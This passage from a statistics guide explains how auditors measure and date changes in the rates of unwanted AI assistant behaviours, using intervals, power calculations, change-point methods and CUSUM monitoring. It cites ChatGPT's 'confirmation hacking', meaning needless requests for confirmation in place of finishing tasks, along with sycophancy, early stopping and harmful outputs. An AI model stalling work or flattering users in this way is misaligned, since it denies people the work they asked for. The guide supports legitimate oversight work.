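Many serious patterns are much rarer than 2%, and a rate per 100,000 turns is easier to read for these than a percentage with several zeros. Williams and colleagues use this unit for 20 unwanted behaviours, including "confirmation hacking", in which ChatGPT asks for needless confirmation or clarification instead of completing the task. Its rate was 45.0 per 100,000 turns with GPT‑5.2 and 17.6 with GPT‑5.4.

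OpenAI's samples contained about 200,000 conversations for GPT‑5.2 and 700,000 for GPT‑5.4, and its grader labelled one turn in each. The rates therefore correspond to about 90 and 123 flagged turns. If the conversations were independent, the 95% intervals would be about 36–54 and 14–21 per 100,000, so the fall is very unlikely to be due to chance.

The usual formula is unreliable when there are only a few cases. For two cases in 1,000 turns, it gives an interval from −0.08% to 0.48%, even though a rate can't be negative. An exact calculation gives 0.02% to 0.72%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns against using the usual formula for samples of fewer than a few hundred, but for a rare pattern even a sample of thousands may be too small.

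#### When the count is zero

Finding no cases doesn't mean that the rate is zero. If the true rate is *p*, the probability of finding none in *n* independent turns is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives the upper limit that *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* uses for side effects in small medical trials:

upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

This is very close to 3/*n*, a shortcut statisticians call the *rule of three*. Zero cases in 100,000 turns are compatible with any rate up to about 3 per 100,000. Equivalently, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) note in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* that a sample of 100,000 has a 95% chance of containing at least one case if the true rate is 0.003%.

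When a medical study reports no harm, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends checking how thoroughly the researchers looked for it, and how many patients they followed and for how long. Both checks apply to an audit. If the counter catches only half of real cases, the upper limit doubles to 6 per 100,000. If 100,000 turns come from 300 users, and the pattern affects some people constantly and others never, the auditor in effect has only 300 observations. Zero occurrences then show only that the pattern probably affects fewer than 1% of users.

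The limit is also higher if one case isn't enough to reveal the behaviour. To look for new kinds of misbehaviour in GPT‑5.4's conversations, Williams and colleagues assumed that their audit would find any kind that appeared at least ten times in 700,000 conversations. Ten cases would be a rate of 1.4 per 100,000, but a behaviour with that true rate would often appear fewer than ten times by chance. To keep the risk of missing any of up to ten new kinds to at most 5%, they raised the threshold to about 2.9 per 100,000, or 20 expected cases. They found nothing new, but they could easily have missed a rarer behaviour.

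#### Ratios with a zero in them

If a pattern appears in none of 100,000 turns before a release and four of 100,000 after it, the ratio of the two rates requires division by zero. *The Upper Limits of Risk Ratios* lists several ways that medical researchers handle this, including reporting only the absolute difference. Williams and colleagues use *Jeffreys smoothing*, which replaces a count of *K* cases in *N* turns with:

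smoothed rate = (*K* + ½) / (*N* + 1)

The smoothed rates are about 0.5 and 4.5 per 100,000, so the rate appears to have risen ninefold. Another common method, Laplace smoothing, uses (*K* + 1) / (*N* + 2) and gives a fivefold rise. If the auditor had found zero cases in 200,000 earlier turns instead of 100,000, Jeffreys smoothing would have given an 18-fold rise.

The ratio therefore depends heavily on the method and the sample size, and the evidence for any rise is weak. If the true rate had stayed the same, there would have been a 1 in 16 chance of all four cases falling in the later period. Smoothing is useful for putting many behaviours on one chart, but for a single behaviour it is clearer to give the counts, "none in 100,000, then four in 100,000".

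#### How many turns an audit needs

An auditor should calculate the required sample before starting. *Power* is the probability that an audit will detect a real change of a given size. For 80% power, at the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, the number of independent turns needed in each period is approximately:

*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the rates before and after the change. For a doubling from 10 to 20 per 100,000, the sum in square brackets is about 0.0003 and the squared difference is 0.00000001, so the auditor needs about 235,000 turns per period. The requirement varies enormously with the rates:

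| Before | After | Independent turns needed per period |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | about 2,300 |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | about 23,500 |
| 10 per 100,000 | 20 per 100,000 | about 235,000 |
| 10 per 100,000 | 12 per 100,000 | about 4.3 million |

In each of the first three rows, the auditor expects about 23 cases before the change and 47 after it. Whether a log is large enough depends on the number of cases, so a log with millions of turns can still be too small if the pattern is rare enough. A design effect of 2.8 would raise the 235,000 to about 660,000.

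An auditor who samples 500 turns a day would need five days on each side of a release to detect the doubling from 1% to 2%, and about 470 days on each side to detect the doubling from 10 to 20 per 100,000. For a pattern that rare, the auditor has to run the counter over the whole log. The counter also has to flag almost no ordinary turns by mistake, because an error rate of even 0.1% on those turns would add 100 false cases per 100,000.

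### Comparing periods with different users and tasks

A rate can rise because people start using the assistant differently. In this invented example, the assistant behaves the same in both months, but users give it more long tasks in March:

| Type of request | January: share of turns | January: rate | March: share of turns | March: rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question | 50% | 0.5% | 30% | 0.5% |
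| Small edit | 40% | 2.0% | 40% | 2.0% |
| Long task | 10% | 6.0% | 30% | 6.0% |
| **All turns** | **100%** | **1.65%** | **100%** | **2.75%** |

The total rises by two-thirds, although the rate for each type of request stays the same. *Standardisation* removes this effect by applying the same mix of requests to both months. The auditor multiplies each March rate by that type's January share and adds the results: 0.5% × 0.5 + 2% × 0.4 + 6% × 0.1 = 1.65%, which is the same as January's rate.

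A change in the mix of users can also change the overall rate. An Anthropic study covered in The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* found that new users interrupt Claude Code in about 5% of turns and experienced users in about 9%. If experienced users' share of turns rose from 20% to 60%, the overall rate would rise from 5.8% to 7.4%. An auditor who treated interruptions as a sign of bad behaviour could then wrongly conclude that Claude Code was getting worse. Phang and colleagues found most of their emotional signals 3 to 10 times as often in voice conversations as in text, so growth in voice use alone could raise the overall rate of those signals.

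If the behaviour changes in only some groups, the standardised result depends on the mix the auditor chose. Suppose the rate for long tasks rose from 6% to 8% in March. The overall rate would rise by 0.2 percentage points with January's mix and by 0.6 points with March's. The first figure is how much worse the assistant would have done at its old work, and the second is the effect on its current work. The auditor should choose the mix before seeing the results and also publish the rate for each group.

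The groups should depend on things the assistant can't influence, such as the user's first request or how long they had used the product before the audit began. Session length would be a poor choice for a pattern such as early stopping, because early stopping adds turns. Comparing only sessions of equal length could then hide part of the problem.

Standardisation can adjust only for differences that the auditor has recorded. If long tasks also became harder between January and March, the rate for that group could rise without any change in the assistant. Finer groups would help, but if the behaviour is rare, many of them would contain no cases.

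### What to publish

A rate is hard to interpret without the following details:

- **Numerator:** the number of turns that showed the pattern, and whether the figure is corrected for the counter's errors.
- **Denominator:** the number and type of turns examined, with the number of sessions and users they came from.
- **Period:** the exact dates, as well as the model versions.
- **Interval:** the range, and whether the calculation allowed for several turns coming from the same user.
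- **Absolute rates:** the rates before and after, next to any percentage change.

Miller recommends publishing the number of questions, the number of groups and the standard error alongside a model's score. Anthropic gave the number of sessions, the number of people and the dates for its study of Claude Code use.

OpenAI announced that its October 2025 update had reduced undesirable responses in sensitive conversations by 65–80%. For live traffic, it gave only percentage changes, as it had for sycophancy in GPT‑5. A 65% reduction could mean a fall from 20% to 7% or from 0.2% to 0.07%.

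Ratios can also draw attention to the wrong behaviour. Williams and colleagues recorded a rise in extremist content from 0.1 to 2.0 per 100,000 turns between GPT‑5 and GPT‑5.1, or 17.9-fold after smoothing. Harassment rose only 2.2-fold, from 32.0 to 70.4, but that was 38.4 more cases per 100,000 turns, compared with 1.9 more for extremism. Extremist content may still deserve more attention because each case could do more harm, but readers need the absolute rates to judge that.

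For an invented audit, the minimum fits into a short paragraph:

> From 1 to 28 February, 100 of 10,000 turns showed the pattern (1.0%; 95% interval 0.7–1.3%). From 1 to 31 March, 200 of 10,000 did (2.0%; 1.5–2.5%). The rate rose by 1.0 percentage point (0.4–1.6). Each month's turns came from 1,000 sessions and about 600 users on the same model version. The intervals allow for repeated turns from the same user, but the counts are not corrected for the counter's errors.

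## Dating when the pattern began

Once an auditor has a rate for each day, the next step is to find the onset, the day the rate rose. The onset is easily confused with the day of the first case in the log, the day of the first complaint, and the day the developer detected the pattern. These four dates can be weeks apart.

The dates of complaints and detection can be poor guides to when a behaviour began. One example is the habit OpenAI's models had of mentioning goblins. OpenAI first counted these mentions in November 2025, after the launch of GPT‑5.1, but thinks the habit may have started earlier. Users had complained about something else, the model's odd overfamiliarity, which led OpenAI to check for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked for those words to be included. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% after the launch, and use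 of "gremlin" by 52%. Without the researcher's request, OpenAI might have detected the habit only months later, when a bigger increase came with GPT‑5.4, though the habit would have begun at the same time.

### Why the first case is a poor estimate

Suppose a pattern begins at a rate of 10 per 100,000 turns, and the log records 500 turns a day. A case will occur once every 20 days on average. The auditor will wait more than 14 days for the first one half the time, and more than 60 days about one time in 20. If the counter catches only 80% of cases, the average wait rises to 25 days.

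The first case can also be far too early. If the pattern had always occurred at 2 per 100,000 turns, six months of older logs would have an 83% chance of containing at least one case. An auditor who took that case as the start could be wrong by months. Searching ten times as many turns from the same assistant's history will also tend to find an earlier first case. If a counter wrongly flags 1% of ordinary turns, the first flagged turn will almost certainly fall on the first day of the log.

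### A change-point estimate worked in full

An auditor can avoid relying on any single case by using the counts for the whole period. In this invented example, the auditor labels 1,000 turns a day for 14 days:

| Day | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cases | 9 | 11 | 10 | 8 | 12 | 10 | 9 | 11 | 19 | 22 | 20 | 18 | 21 | 20 |

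The count roughly doubles after day 8, which is clear without any calculation. The calculation is useful because it also gives the probability that the pattern began on each neighbouring day.

The simplest model has one rate up to some day and another rate afterwards. The day where the rate switches is the *change point*, and there are 13 places to put it. For each of them, the auditor averages the counts on either side and scores how well the two averages fit the data. The score comes from the *Poisson distribution*, which describes how many rare, independent events occur in a day when their average number is constant. If the average is *m*, the probability of a count of *x* is *m*ˣ*e*⁻ᵐ / *x*!. Adding up the logarithms of these probabilities for all 14 days gives the *log-likelihood*, and a higher value means a better fit. Several terms are the same wherever the split goes, so the auditor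 can drop them and compare only:

score = *A* × ln(*A* / *k*) + *B* × ln(*B* / (14 − *k*))

Here *A* is the number of cases in the first *k* days and *B* the number in the remaining days. If the number of turns varied from day to day, the auditor would divide by turns instead of days.

A split after day 8 gives 80 cases before and 120 after, with daily averages of 10 and 20, and a score of 80 ln 10 + 120 ln 20 = 543.69. A split after day 7 scores 541.62, or 2.07 lower, and a split after day 9 scores 540.96, or 2.73 lower. To turn these differences into probabilities, the auditor gives each split a weight of *e* to the power of minus its difference from the best score. The best split has a weight of 1, its neighbours have weights of 0.126 and 0.065, and all 13 weights add up to about 1.204. If the auditor thought every split equally likely beforehand, the probability that day 9 was the first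 raised day is 1 / 1.204, or about 83%.

| First raised day | Average before | Average after | Score below the best | Probability | Probability with a design effect of 2.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9.0 | 14.7 | 10.64 | under 0.1% | 0.9% |
| 3 | 10.0 | 15.0 | 10.19 | under 0.1% | 1.0% |
| 4 | 10.0 | 15.5 | 9.17 | under 0.1% | 1.5% |
| 5 | 9.5 | 16.2 | 6.97 | 0.1% | 3.3% |
| 6 | 10.0 | 16.7 | 6.55 | 0.1% | 3.8% |
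| 7 | 10.0 | 17.5 | 4.83 | 0.7% | 7.1% |
| 8 | 9.9 | 18.7 | 2.07 | 10.5% | 19.0% |
| **9** | **10.0** | **20.0** | **0** | **83.1%** | **39.8%** |
| 10 | 11.0 | 20.2 | 2.73 | 5.4% | 15.0% |
| 11 | 12.1 | 19.8 | 6.35 | 0.1% | 4.1% |
| 12 | 12.8 | 19.7 | 8.27 | under 0.1% | 2.1% |
| 13 | 13.3 | 20.5 | 9.00 | under 0.1% | 1.6% |
| 14 | 13.8 | 20.0 | 10.74 | under 0.1% | 0.9% |

The 83% is approximate because the calculation treats the best-fitting averages for each split as the true rates. This makes little difference here, since averaging over every possible pair of rates, with equal prior weight on each, also gives about 83%. The result depends much more on the assumptions that the rate changed exactly once and that it changed overnight.

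The last column makes a simple allowance for clustering by dividing every difference in score by 2.8, the design effect from the previous section, before calculating the weights. The best date doesn't change, but its probability drops from 83% to 40%. Days 8 to 10 together held 99% of the probability before the adjustment, whereas even days 5 to 12 hold only 94% after it. The invented counts are also unusually smooth. Real daily counts with an average of 10 typically differ from it by about 3, and by more if the turns are clustered.

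The calculation gives a best day even when nothing has changed, so the auditor also needs to score a constant rate. For these counts, a constant rate scores 11.84 below the best split. To check whether chance could produce a gap this large, the auditor can simulate thousands of series with a constant rate, search each one for its best split, and count how often the gap is at least as large. This would happen in far fewer than one in a thousand series. The simulation has to include the search because the best of 13 splits usually scores higher than one split chosen in advance, even when the rate is constant.

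An auditor who gives extra prior weight to the developer's release days may get a sharper estimate of when the pattern began, but can't then use that date as independent evidence that a release caused it.

### Trends and weekly cycles

The two-rate model can be badly wrong when the rate was already climbing. If a pattern rose by the same small amount every day for a month, the search would still pick a day near the middle, even though nothing special happened that day. A weekly cycle can also produce a false date. If people use a coding assistant for different work at weekends, a log that ends on a Sunday may appear to contain a change on the Saturday.

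*Interrupted time series* analysis deals with both. The method is common in public health, and Lopez Bernal, Cummins and Gasparrini (2016), in *Interrupted time series regression for the evaluation of public health interventions*, explain it using Italy's ban on smoking in public places, which began on 10 January 2005. The analyst fits a trend to the period before a known date, extends it past that date, and measures how far the later data depart from it. The original tutorial contained a misleading formula. The correct one, from their *Corrigendum* (2020), is:

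*Y* = *β*₀ + *β*₁*T* + *β*₂*X* + *β*₃(*T* − *T*₀)*X*

*Y* is the rate at time *T*, *T*₀ is the date of the change, and *X* is 0 before that date and 1 after it. *β*₀ is the starting level and *β*₁ is the existing trend. *β*₂ is the sudden jump at the change, and *β*₃ is how much steeper the trend becomes afterwards.

The correction can change the sign of *β*₂. Suppose a rate climbs by 0.01 percentage points a day, jumps by 0.5 points on day 60, and then climbs by an extra 0.02 points a day. In the correct formula, *β*₂ is 0.5. The original formula multiplied *β*₃ by *T* instead of by (*T* − *T*₀), so *β*₂ would be −0.7 for the same line. An auditor who read that as the jump would think the assistant had improved.

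To handle a weekly cycle, the auditor can add a term for each day of the week. Lopez Bernal and colleagues made the equivalent adjustment for seasons in 59 months of hospital admissions for heart attacks and similar acute events. They found that admissions were about 11% lower after a smoking ban, and the seasonal adjustment barely changed this estimate. The monthly counts varied more than a Poisson distribution allows, so they also scaled up the uncertainty, which raised the upper end of the interval for the ratio of the new rate to the old from 0.933 to 0.953.

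Interrupted time series analysis needs a date from outside the data, such as one given in a release note. It estimates the change at that date and doesn't search for a better one. Lopez Bernal and colleagues also advise choosing the expected shape of the change in advance (a jump, a new slope, a delayed change), because analysts who choose it after seeing the data are more likely to mistake random variation for an effect. An auditor who tries 30 dates and reports the one with the most impressive result has done a change-point search, and needs to account for all 30 attempts.

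### Several changes in one log

A log that covers several months may contain more than one onset, and some repairs. For example, three changes lowered Claude Code's quality in the spring of 2026. Anthropic says it introduced them on March 4, March 26 and April 16 and reversed or fixed them on April 7, April 10 and April 20. If all three affected a behaviour, its rate could have changed six times in seven weeks, and a search for a single split would find at most one of these dates.

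The method can be extended to any number of splits by adding a penalty for each, so that a new split has to improve the fit by more than the penalty. *Optimal detection of changepoints with a linear computational cost* (Killick, Fearnhead and Eckley, 2011) describes an efficient way to find the best set of splits, called PELT (Pruned Exact Linear Time). The misfit of each segment is usually measured as minus twice its log-likelihood. A common penalty is the number of extra parameters in the model multiplied by the natural logarithm of the number of data points. In the 14-day example, each split adds a rate and a date, so the penalty is 2 × ln 14, or about 5.3. The split after day 8 lowers the total misfit by 23.7, well above the penalty. The best second split would lower it by only another 0.2, so the method keeps just one split.

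For each day in turn, PELT finds the division of the log up to that day with the lowest total score. It tries earlier days as the last split, adding the lowest score up to the earlier day, which it has already calculated, the score of the segment since then, and one penalty. It permanently discards an earlier day if putting the last split at the current day instead would give an equal or lower score for any future data. This saves time without changing the answer.

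An older method, binary segmentation, finds the best single split, then looks for further splits within each half. It is usually faster but can miss a temporary problem. Suppose a pattern averages 10 cases a day for 10 days, 20 a day for the next four, and 10 a day for another 10 after a repair. The best single split lowers the cost by about 4.1, less than the penalty of 6.4, so binary segmentation stops and reports no change. The two splits together lower it by 24.6, nearly twice their combined penalty, and PELT finds both. Some real faults are this short, such as Anthropic's April 16 instruction to keep replies short, which was in place for four days.

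PELT's speed rarely matters for a single pattern, because a year of daily counts has only about 67,000 possible segments and a laptop can score them all quickly. The speed becomes useful when the auditor has hourly counts for hundreds of phrases.

Choosing the penalty is partly a judgment. A low penalty turns random variation into a series of small onsets, and a high one merges real changes. The Poisson score and the speed results of Killick and colleagues both assume that data within a segment are independent. Clustered turns make daily counts vary more, so the standard penalty will allow too many splits. Dividing the savings by the design effect, as in the worked example, is a reasonable adjustment.

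### Watching for an onset as it happens

A developer that monitors an assistant continuously, by contrast, has to decide each day whether to raise an alarm, without seeing the logs from later days.

The *CUSUM* (cumulative sum) method keeps a running total of the evidence for a rise. Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, explain that each new observation adds the logarithm of how much more likely it is under the new rate than under the old one. If the total would fall below zero, it resets to zero, so a long quiet period can't build up a reserve that hides a later rise. To watch for an increase from 10 cases a day to 20, the rule is:

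new total = the larger of 0 and (old total + cases × ln 2 − 10)

A day needs at least 15 cases to push the total up. In the 14-day example, the total is zero through day 8, then rises to 3.2 on day 9, 8.4 on day 10 and 12.3 on day 11. The date of the alarm depends on the threshold:

| Threshold | Alarm | Average time between false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Day 9 | At least 20 days |
| 5 | Day 10 | At least 148 days |
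| 10 | Day 11 | At least 22,000 days |

The last column is *e* to the power of the threshold. It assumes that the counts are independent and that the old rate is correct. If the old rate was really 12 cases a day, false alarms would be more common.

A cautious threshold delays the alarm by only a day or two when the number of cases doubles, but by much longer when the increase is small. With a threshold of 5, even a CUSUM designed to detect an increase from 10 cases a day to 12 would take roughly 27 days to trigger an alarm. In an example from Xie and colleagues, the average of some noisy data shifts by a tenth of a standard deviation after 500 observations. With a threshold of 2, the alarm came 60 observations after the shift. A threshold of 1 would have been quicker, but it caused a false alarm at observation 112.

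The alarm shows when the change was detected, but a better estimate of when it began is the day after the CUSUM total was last zero. In the example, that is day 9 whichever threshold the developer chose. Xie and colleagues point out that the CUSUM total already contains the most likely change point, so this date is the same kind of estimate as the best split.

*Bayesian online change-point detection* gives a probability instead of an alarm. Adams and MacKay (2007), in *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection*, track the *run length*, the time since the last change. The method holds a probability for every possible run length and updates them all when a new count arrives:

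1. For each run length, use the data from that run alone to predict the new count, and note how probable the actual count was.
2. Divide each run's probability between two outcomes: the run continues and becomes one day longer, or a change ends it and the run length returns to zero. The *hazard*, the assumed probability of a change on any given day, sets the shares.
3. Rescale all the probabilities so that they add up to 1.

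In a simplified version, the rate can only be 10 or 20 cases a day, begins at 10, and has a 1% chance of rising each day. With the counts above, the probability that the rate has already risen is about 21% after day 9 and 98% after day 10. The full method isn't given the rates in advance, so it usually takes longer to reach a high probability. Adams and MacKay applied it to British coal-mining disasters between 1851 and 1962, using weekly counts and assuming that changes came about 1,000 weeks apart. An auditor also has to assume a gap between changes, and with few cases the result can depend heavily on that choice. This method suits a developer that wants to see how its confidence changes from day to day, while CUSUM is better for one that needs a fixed rule for when to investigate.

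Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, argues for using such alarms on deployed language models but warns that their conversations break the usual assumption that data are independent. Users adapt to earlier replies, and each reply becomes part of the context for the next. A developer should therefore set the threshold using past logs from stable periods, where it can see how often false alarms occur. Xie adds that old calibrations may no longer hold after an alarm. An auditor should therefore recheck the counter's error rates before trusting the size of the rise.

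### Finding words that rose without choosing them first

All these methods need a pattern that someone has already defined. Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2025), in *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, instead searched for changes in the frequency of every common word. To find out how many scientists were using language models to write abstracts, they borrowed an idea from studies of excess deaths in the pandemic. They predicted how often each word would have appeared if nothing had changed, then compared this with how often it did appear.

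Their data were 15.1 million abstracts published from 2010 to 2024. For each word, they took the share of abstracts containing it in 2021 and 2022 and extended the trend to 2024. They left out 2023 because language models might already have affected it. The expected share is:

expected share in 2024 = share in 2022 + 2 × (share in 2022 − share in 2021)

If the word had become rarer between 2021 and 2022, they treated the difference as zero, so the expected share never fell below the 2022 level. They then calculated two measures. The *gap* is the observed share minus the expected share and picks out common words, such as "potential", which had a gap of 5.2 percentage points. The *ratio* is the observed share divided by the expected share and picks out rare words, such as "delves", which was 28 times as frequent as expected.

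An auditor could do this with months instead of years. If a phrase appears in 2.0% of replies in January and 2.2% in February, and the suspected update went out during March, the expected share for April is 2.2% + 2 × 0.2%, or 2.6%. An observed share of 4.1% gives a gap of 1.5 points and a ratio of about 1.6. Comparing April directly with February would give a gap of 1.9 points. A trend estimated from two months is unreliable, so an auditor with more history should use it.

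Kobak and colleagues also ran the method on earlier years to see how large such gaps are when nothing unusual has happened. No word had a gap above one percentage point in any year from 2013 to 2019. This comparison is essential because a search through 26,657 words will find some that rose by chance. An auditor with a small log should also identify the words in conversations from half the users, then measure the rise in conversations from the other half.

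By combining words, the study concluded that language models had processed at least 13.5% of the abstracts from 2024. The true share could be higher because a model can process an abstract without leaving any of the marker words in it. Kobak and colleagues acknowledge that the method can't separate different causes of a rise, including people picking up the models' favourite words. In a log of an assistant's own replies, a new topic could also make some words more common. The researchers removed boilerplate, such as copyright notices and citation instructions, from 286,744 abstracts, because a journal that began adding it would otherwise have seemed to change its vocabulary. The equivalent in a chat log is text that the harness adds to every reply from a certain version onwards.

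The method gives only a rough date, since comparing February with April can't show when between them the use of a phrase rose sharply. An auditor can use it to find candidate phrases and then run a change-point search on their daily counts.

### Gradual rollouts

Developers often release a change to a small share of traffic first. The share that the change has reached is its exposure, and the observed rate is a mixture of the old and new rates:

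observed rate = *b* + *f*(*t*) × (*r* − *b*)

Here *b* is the old rate, *r* is the new rate and *f*(*t*) is the exposure at time *t*. Suppose the old rate is 1%, the new rate is 3%, and the rollout begins on day 8:

| Day | 1–7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12–14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 0% | 5% | 10% | 25% | 50% | 100% |
| Observed rate | 1.0% | 1.1% | 1.2% | 1.5% | 2.0% | 3.0% |

If there are 1,000 turns a day and the counts match these rates exactly, the two-rate model gives day 11 as the first day at the higher rate, three days after the first users received the change. An auditor who relied on that date would examine the wrong day's releases.

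An auditor who knows the exposure can plot the observed rate against it. The points should lie near a straight line that starts at *b* and reaches *r* at full exposure. In the example, moving from 25% to 50% exposure adds 0.5 points, so full exposure should add 2. The auditor can therefore estimate *r* before the rollout is complete, but the estimate is rough, because at 10% exposure an error of 0.1 points in the observed rate becomes an error of 1 point in *r*. If the rate began to rise while exposure was still zero, something else must have started the rise.

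The exposure in the formula, *f*, is the share of all turns that come from users who have received the change. If the first 10% of users to receive it produce 25% of all turns, *f* is 0.25. The formula also assumes that early recipients use the assistant in the same way as everyone else. This assumption is safe if the developer chose them at random, but doubtful if they volunteered.

Anthropic's three infrastructure faults of August 2025 show how misleading a partial rollout can be. Its postmortem gives these dates:

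| Fault | Began | Models affected | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong type of server | August 5; spread further from August 29 | Sonnet 4 | From September 4 |
| Stray characters, such as Thai words in English replies | August 25 | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | September 2 |
| Faulty selection of the next token (a word or part of one) | August 25 or 26 | Haiku 3.5; possibly Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | September 4 for Haiku 3.5; September 12 for Opus 3 |

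The postmortem gives both August 25 and August 26 for the third fault, so even a developer's own account may not establish the exact day.

The routing fault from the previous section grew from 0.8% of requests on August 5 to 16% in the worst hour, on August 31. Anthropic traces the growth to a routine load-balancing change on August 29, which began sending more requests to the wrong servers. Suppose that each turn is one request and that an unwanted pattern appears in 1% of normal turns and 30% of misrouted ones. The overall rate would rise from 1% to only 1.23% on August 5, but to 5.6% in the worst hour. By the formula in the previous section, an auditor would need about 32,000 turns on each side to detect the first rise reliably. Collecting that many at 1,000 turns a day would take 32 days, but the second rise began 24 days after the first. Detecting a rise to the worst hour's level would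 take only about 230 turns on each side.

Almost any dating method would therefore have given August 29 as the onset. Users began reporting worse replies in early August, but Anthropic couldn't distinguish these reports from the usual complaints. It opened an investigation in late August as the reports became more frequent and persistent. Negative reports spiked on August 29, but Anthropic did not immediately connect the spike with the load-balancing change, which had seemed ordinary. An investigator who took August 29 as the onset would have been right about when the problem became serious, but would have wrongly ruled out the fault introduced on August 5. A report on such a case should give both the date the fault was introduced and the date the problem became serious.

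The dates also depended on which platform people used to access Claude. Misrouting affected up to 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's cloud from August 12, and fewer than 0.0004% of requests on Google's between August 27 and September 16. An auditor with logs from only one of these platforms could have found dates for the fault that were correct only for that platform.

Splitting the log into groups helps when a change affects only some conversations. The fault that Anthropic introduced in Claude Code on March 26, 2026 repeatedly deleted the model's earlier reasoning, but only in sessions that had been idle for more than an hour. If such sessions accounted for 5% of turns, and a pattern in them rose from 2% to 12%, the overall rate would rise only from 2% to 2.5%. A separate count of those sessions would make the onset clear. Anthropic says that its three changes that spring each affected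 different traffic on a different schedule, so their combined effect looked like a broad, inconsistent decline.

### Lining turns up by version instead of by date

If the log records which version served each turn, the auditor can often remove the effect of a gradual rollout. The auditor treats the day of each user's first turn on the new version as day zero and compares the days before and after it. A rise that took two weeks because people updated at different times then appears as a sharp step. Comparing the same users before and after also keeps the auditor from mistaking differences between early and late updaters for an effect of the new version.

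It helps to keep the calendar date as well. In this invented log, one version of a coding assistant replaces another over two weeks, and the table shows two ways in which the rate could behave:

| | Old version, week 1 | Old version, week 2 | New version, week 1 | New version, week 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The rate follows the version | 1% | 1% | 3% | 3% |
| The rate follows the calendar | 1% | 3% | 1% | 3% |

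In the first case, the behaviour began for each user on the day they updated, so no single calendar date is correct for everyone. In the second, something changed for all users between the two weeks, such as a model update on the developer's servers, and the start date doesn't depend on the software version. A plain daily chart could look much the same in both cases.

A version label is useful for dating a behaviour only if it covers everything that changed. OpenAI compared how often each model release mentioned goblins and found that the rate generally rose from one release to the next. But it fell partway through the life of GPT‑5.4 Thinking, because OpenAI withdrew one of ChatGPT's optional personalities in mid-March. It rose again with GPT‑5.5, which never had the personality. An average for all of GPT‑5.4 Thinking would have hidden the drop, so the auditor should also search for change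 points within each version.

Some auditors don't know when the model behind their assistant changed, because the provider doesn't announce it. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes a way to detect such changes from outside. The researchers repeatedly requested a single token from each model, along with the probabilities it assigned to possible tokens. A change in these probabilities suggests that the provider has altered the model or the system that runs it. The researchers checked 189 services from ten providers every hour for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in models with publicly available weights. Two of the providers they contacted, Lambda and Nebius AI, declined to share details.

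An auditor could mark such dates on the chart of daily rates. They show only that something about the service changed, and the change may not have affected the pattern. The method also works only if the provider reveals the probabilities and someone is already collecting them before the change.

### When the log begins after the onset

Sometimes the rate is already high on the first day of the log, perhaps because older transcripts have expired. A change-point search will then find nothing, and an auditor might wrongly conclude that the assistant has always behaved this way. The log gives only a latest possible start date. If the log starts on February 1 and the rate is a steady 2%, the auditor can conclude that the pattern was already occurring in about 2% of turns by that date, and that any rise to that level came earlier.

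A very short record of the old rate is nearly as bad as none. If the log in the worked example had begun on day 8, with one normal day before the rise, the best split would beat a constant rate by 2.1 instead of 11.8. Chance could easily produce a gap of that size. The best estimate would still be day 9, but the auditor would have little reason to believe the rate had changed.

Other records can sometimes narrow the range. Saved transcripts from an earlier complaint can prove that the pattern existed by a certain date, although they can't be used to estimate its rate. If the log records versions and some users were still on an old one in February, their turns may show the earlier rate. An auditor who finds 1% among those users and 2% among everyone else has reason to think the rise came with the newer version, and can use its release date as the earliest likely onset. Users still on the old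 version may be unusual, so it is safer to report a range, such as "between the release on January 12 and the start of the log on February 1", than a single day.

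## Finding the change responsible and checking the repair

An auditor who has dated the onset of a behaviour will usually find that the developer changed something at about the same time. This is weak evidence that the change caused the behaviour, because developers change things often. Suppose a developer releases something on a third of days, at random, and the auditor can narrow the onset to a three-day window. There is about a 70% chance (1 − (2/3)³) that at least one release falls in that window, even if no release affected the behaviour.

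Several changes often arrive together. OpenAI's *ChatGPT — Release Notes* lists at least four under August 25, 2026: scheduled tasks could start when an email arrived, users could share those tasks, free users could have up to three, and the ChatGPT Work browser could act on websites that require signing in. If an unwanted behaviour began that day, its start date would not show which of these changes was responsible. The new features also give people new things to ask for, so the mix of requests could change that day too.

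People's habits can shift for other reasons too. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) plots monthly data on how much the complexity of people's writing varies. On Reddit, the variation dropped sharply after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022, which is consistent with people having begun to write with it. In scientific papers on ArXiv, the decline began before the launch. The Reddit data alone would have made the launch look like a convincing explanation.

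### Listing every change

The auditor needs a dated list of every change, announced or not, to model versions, system prompts, default settings, tools, rules for shortening the history, routing between servers, and training rewards and data. For each change, the list should give when it began and ended, how much traffic it reached each day, and which kinds of turn it could affect.

Exact times matter when a provider replaces a model without renaming it. Xiaomi released MiMo-V2.6-Pro on September 22, 2026. Wu and colleagues report that it replaced the model with a less repetitive version under the same name at 6 a.m. Chinese time on September 25. That was 10 p.m. on September 24 in Universal Time, so a log in one time zone and a change list in the other would show different dates for the replacement.

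The list should also show what the model received, which may differ from what anyone meant to send. In July 2025, a code update accidentally restored some retired instructions to Grok, the chatbot that xAI runs on the social network X. The update was live for 16 hours before the company temporarily disabled the chatbot, according to the statement in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. A list of deliberate edits to the prompt would not have included this change, but saving the full prompt every day and comparing the copies would have revealed it.

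With the list complete, the auditor can cross out changes that reached users only after the onset, and write down what each remaining change would predict. In this invented example, the rate began to rise on March 12:

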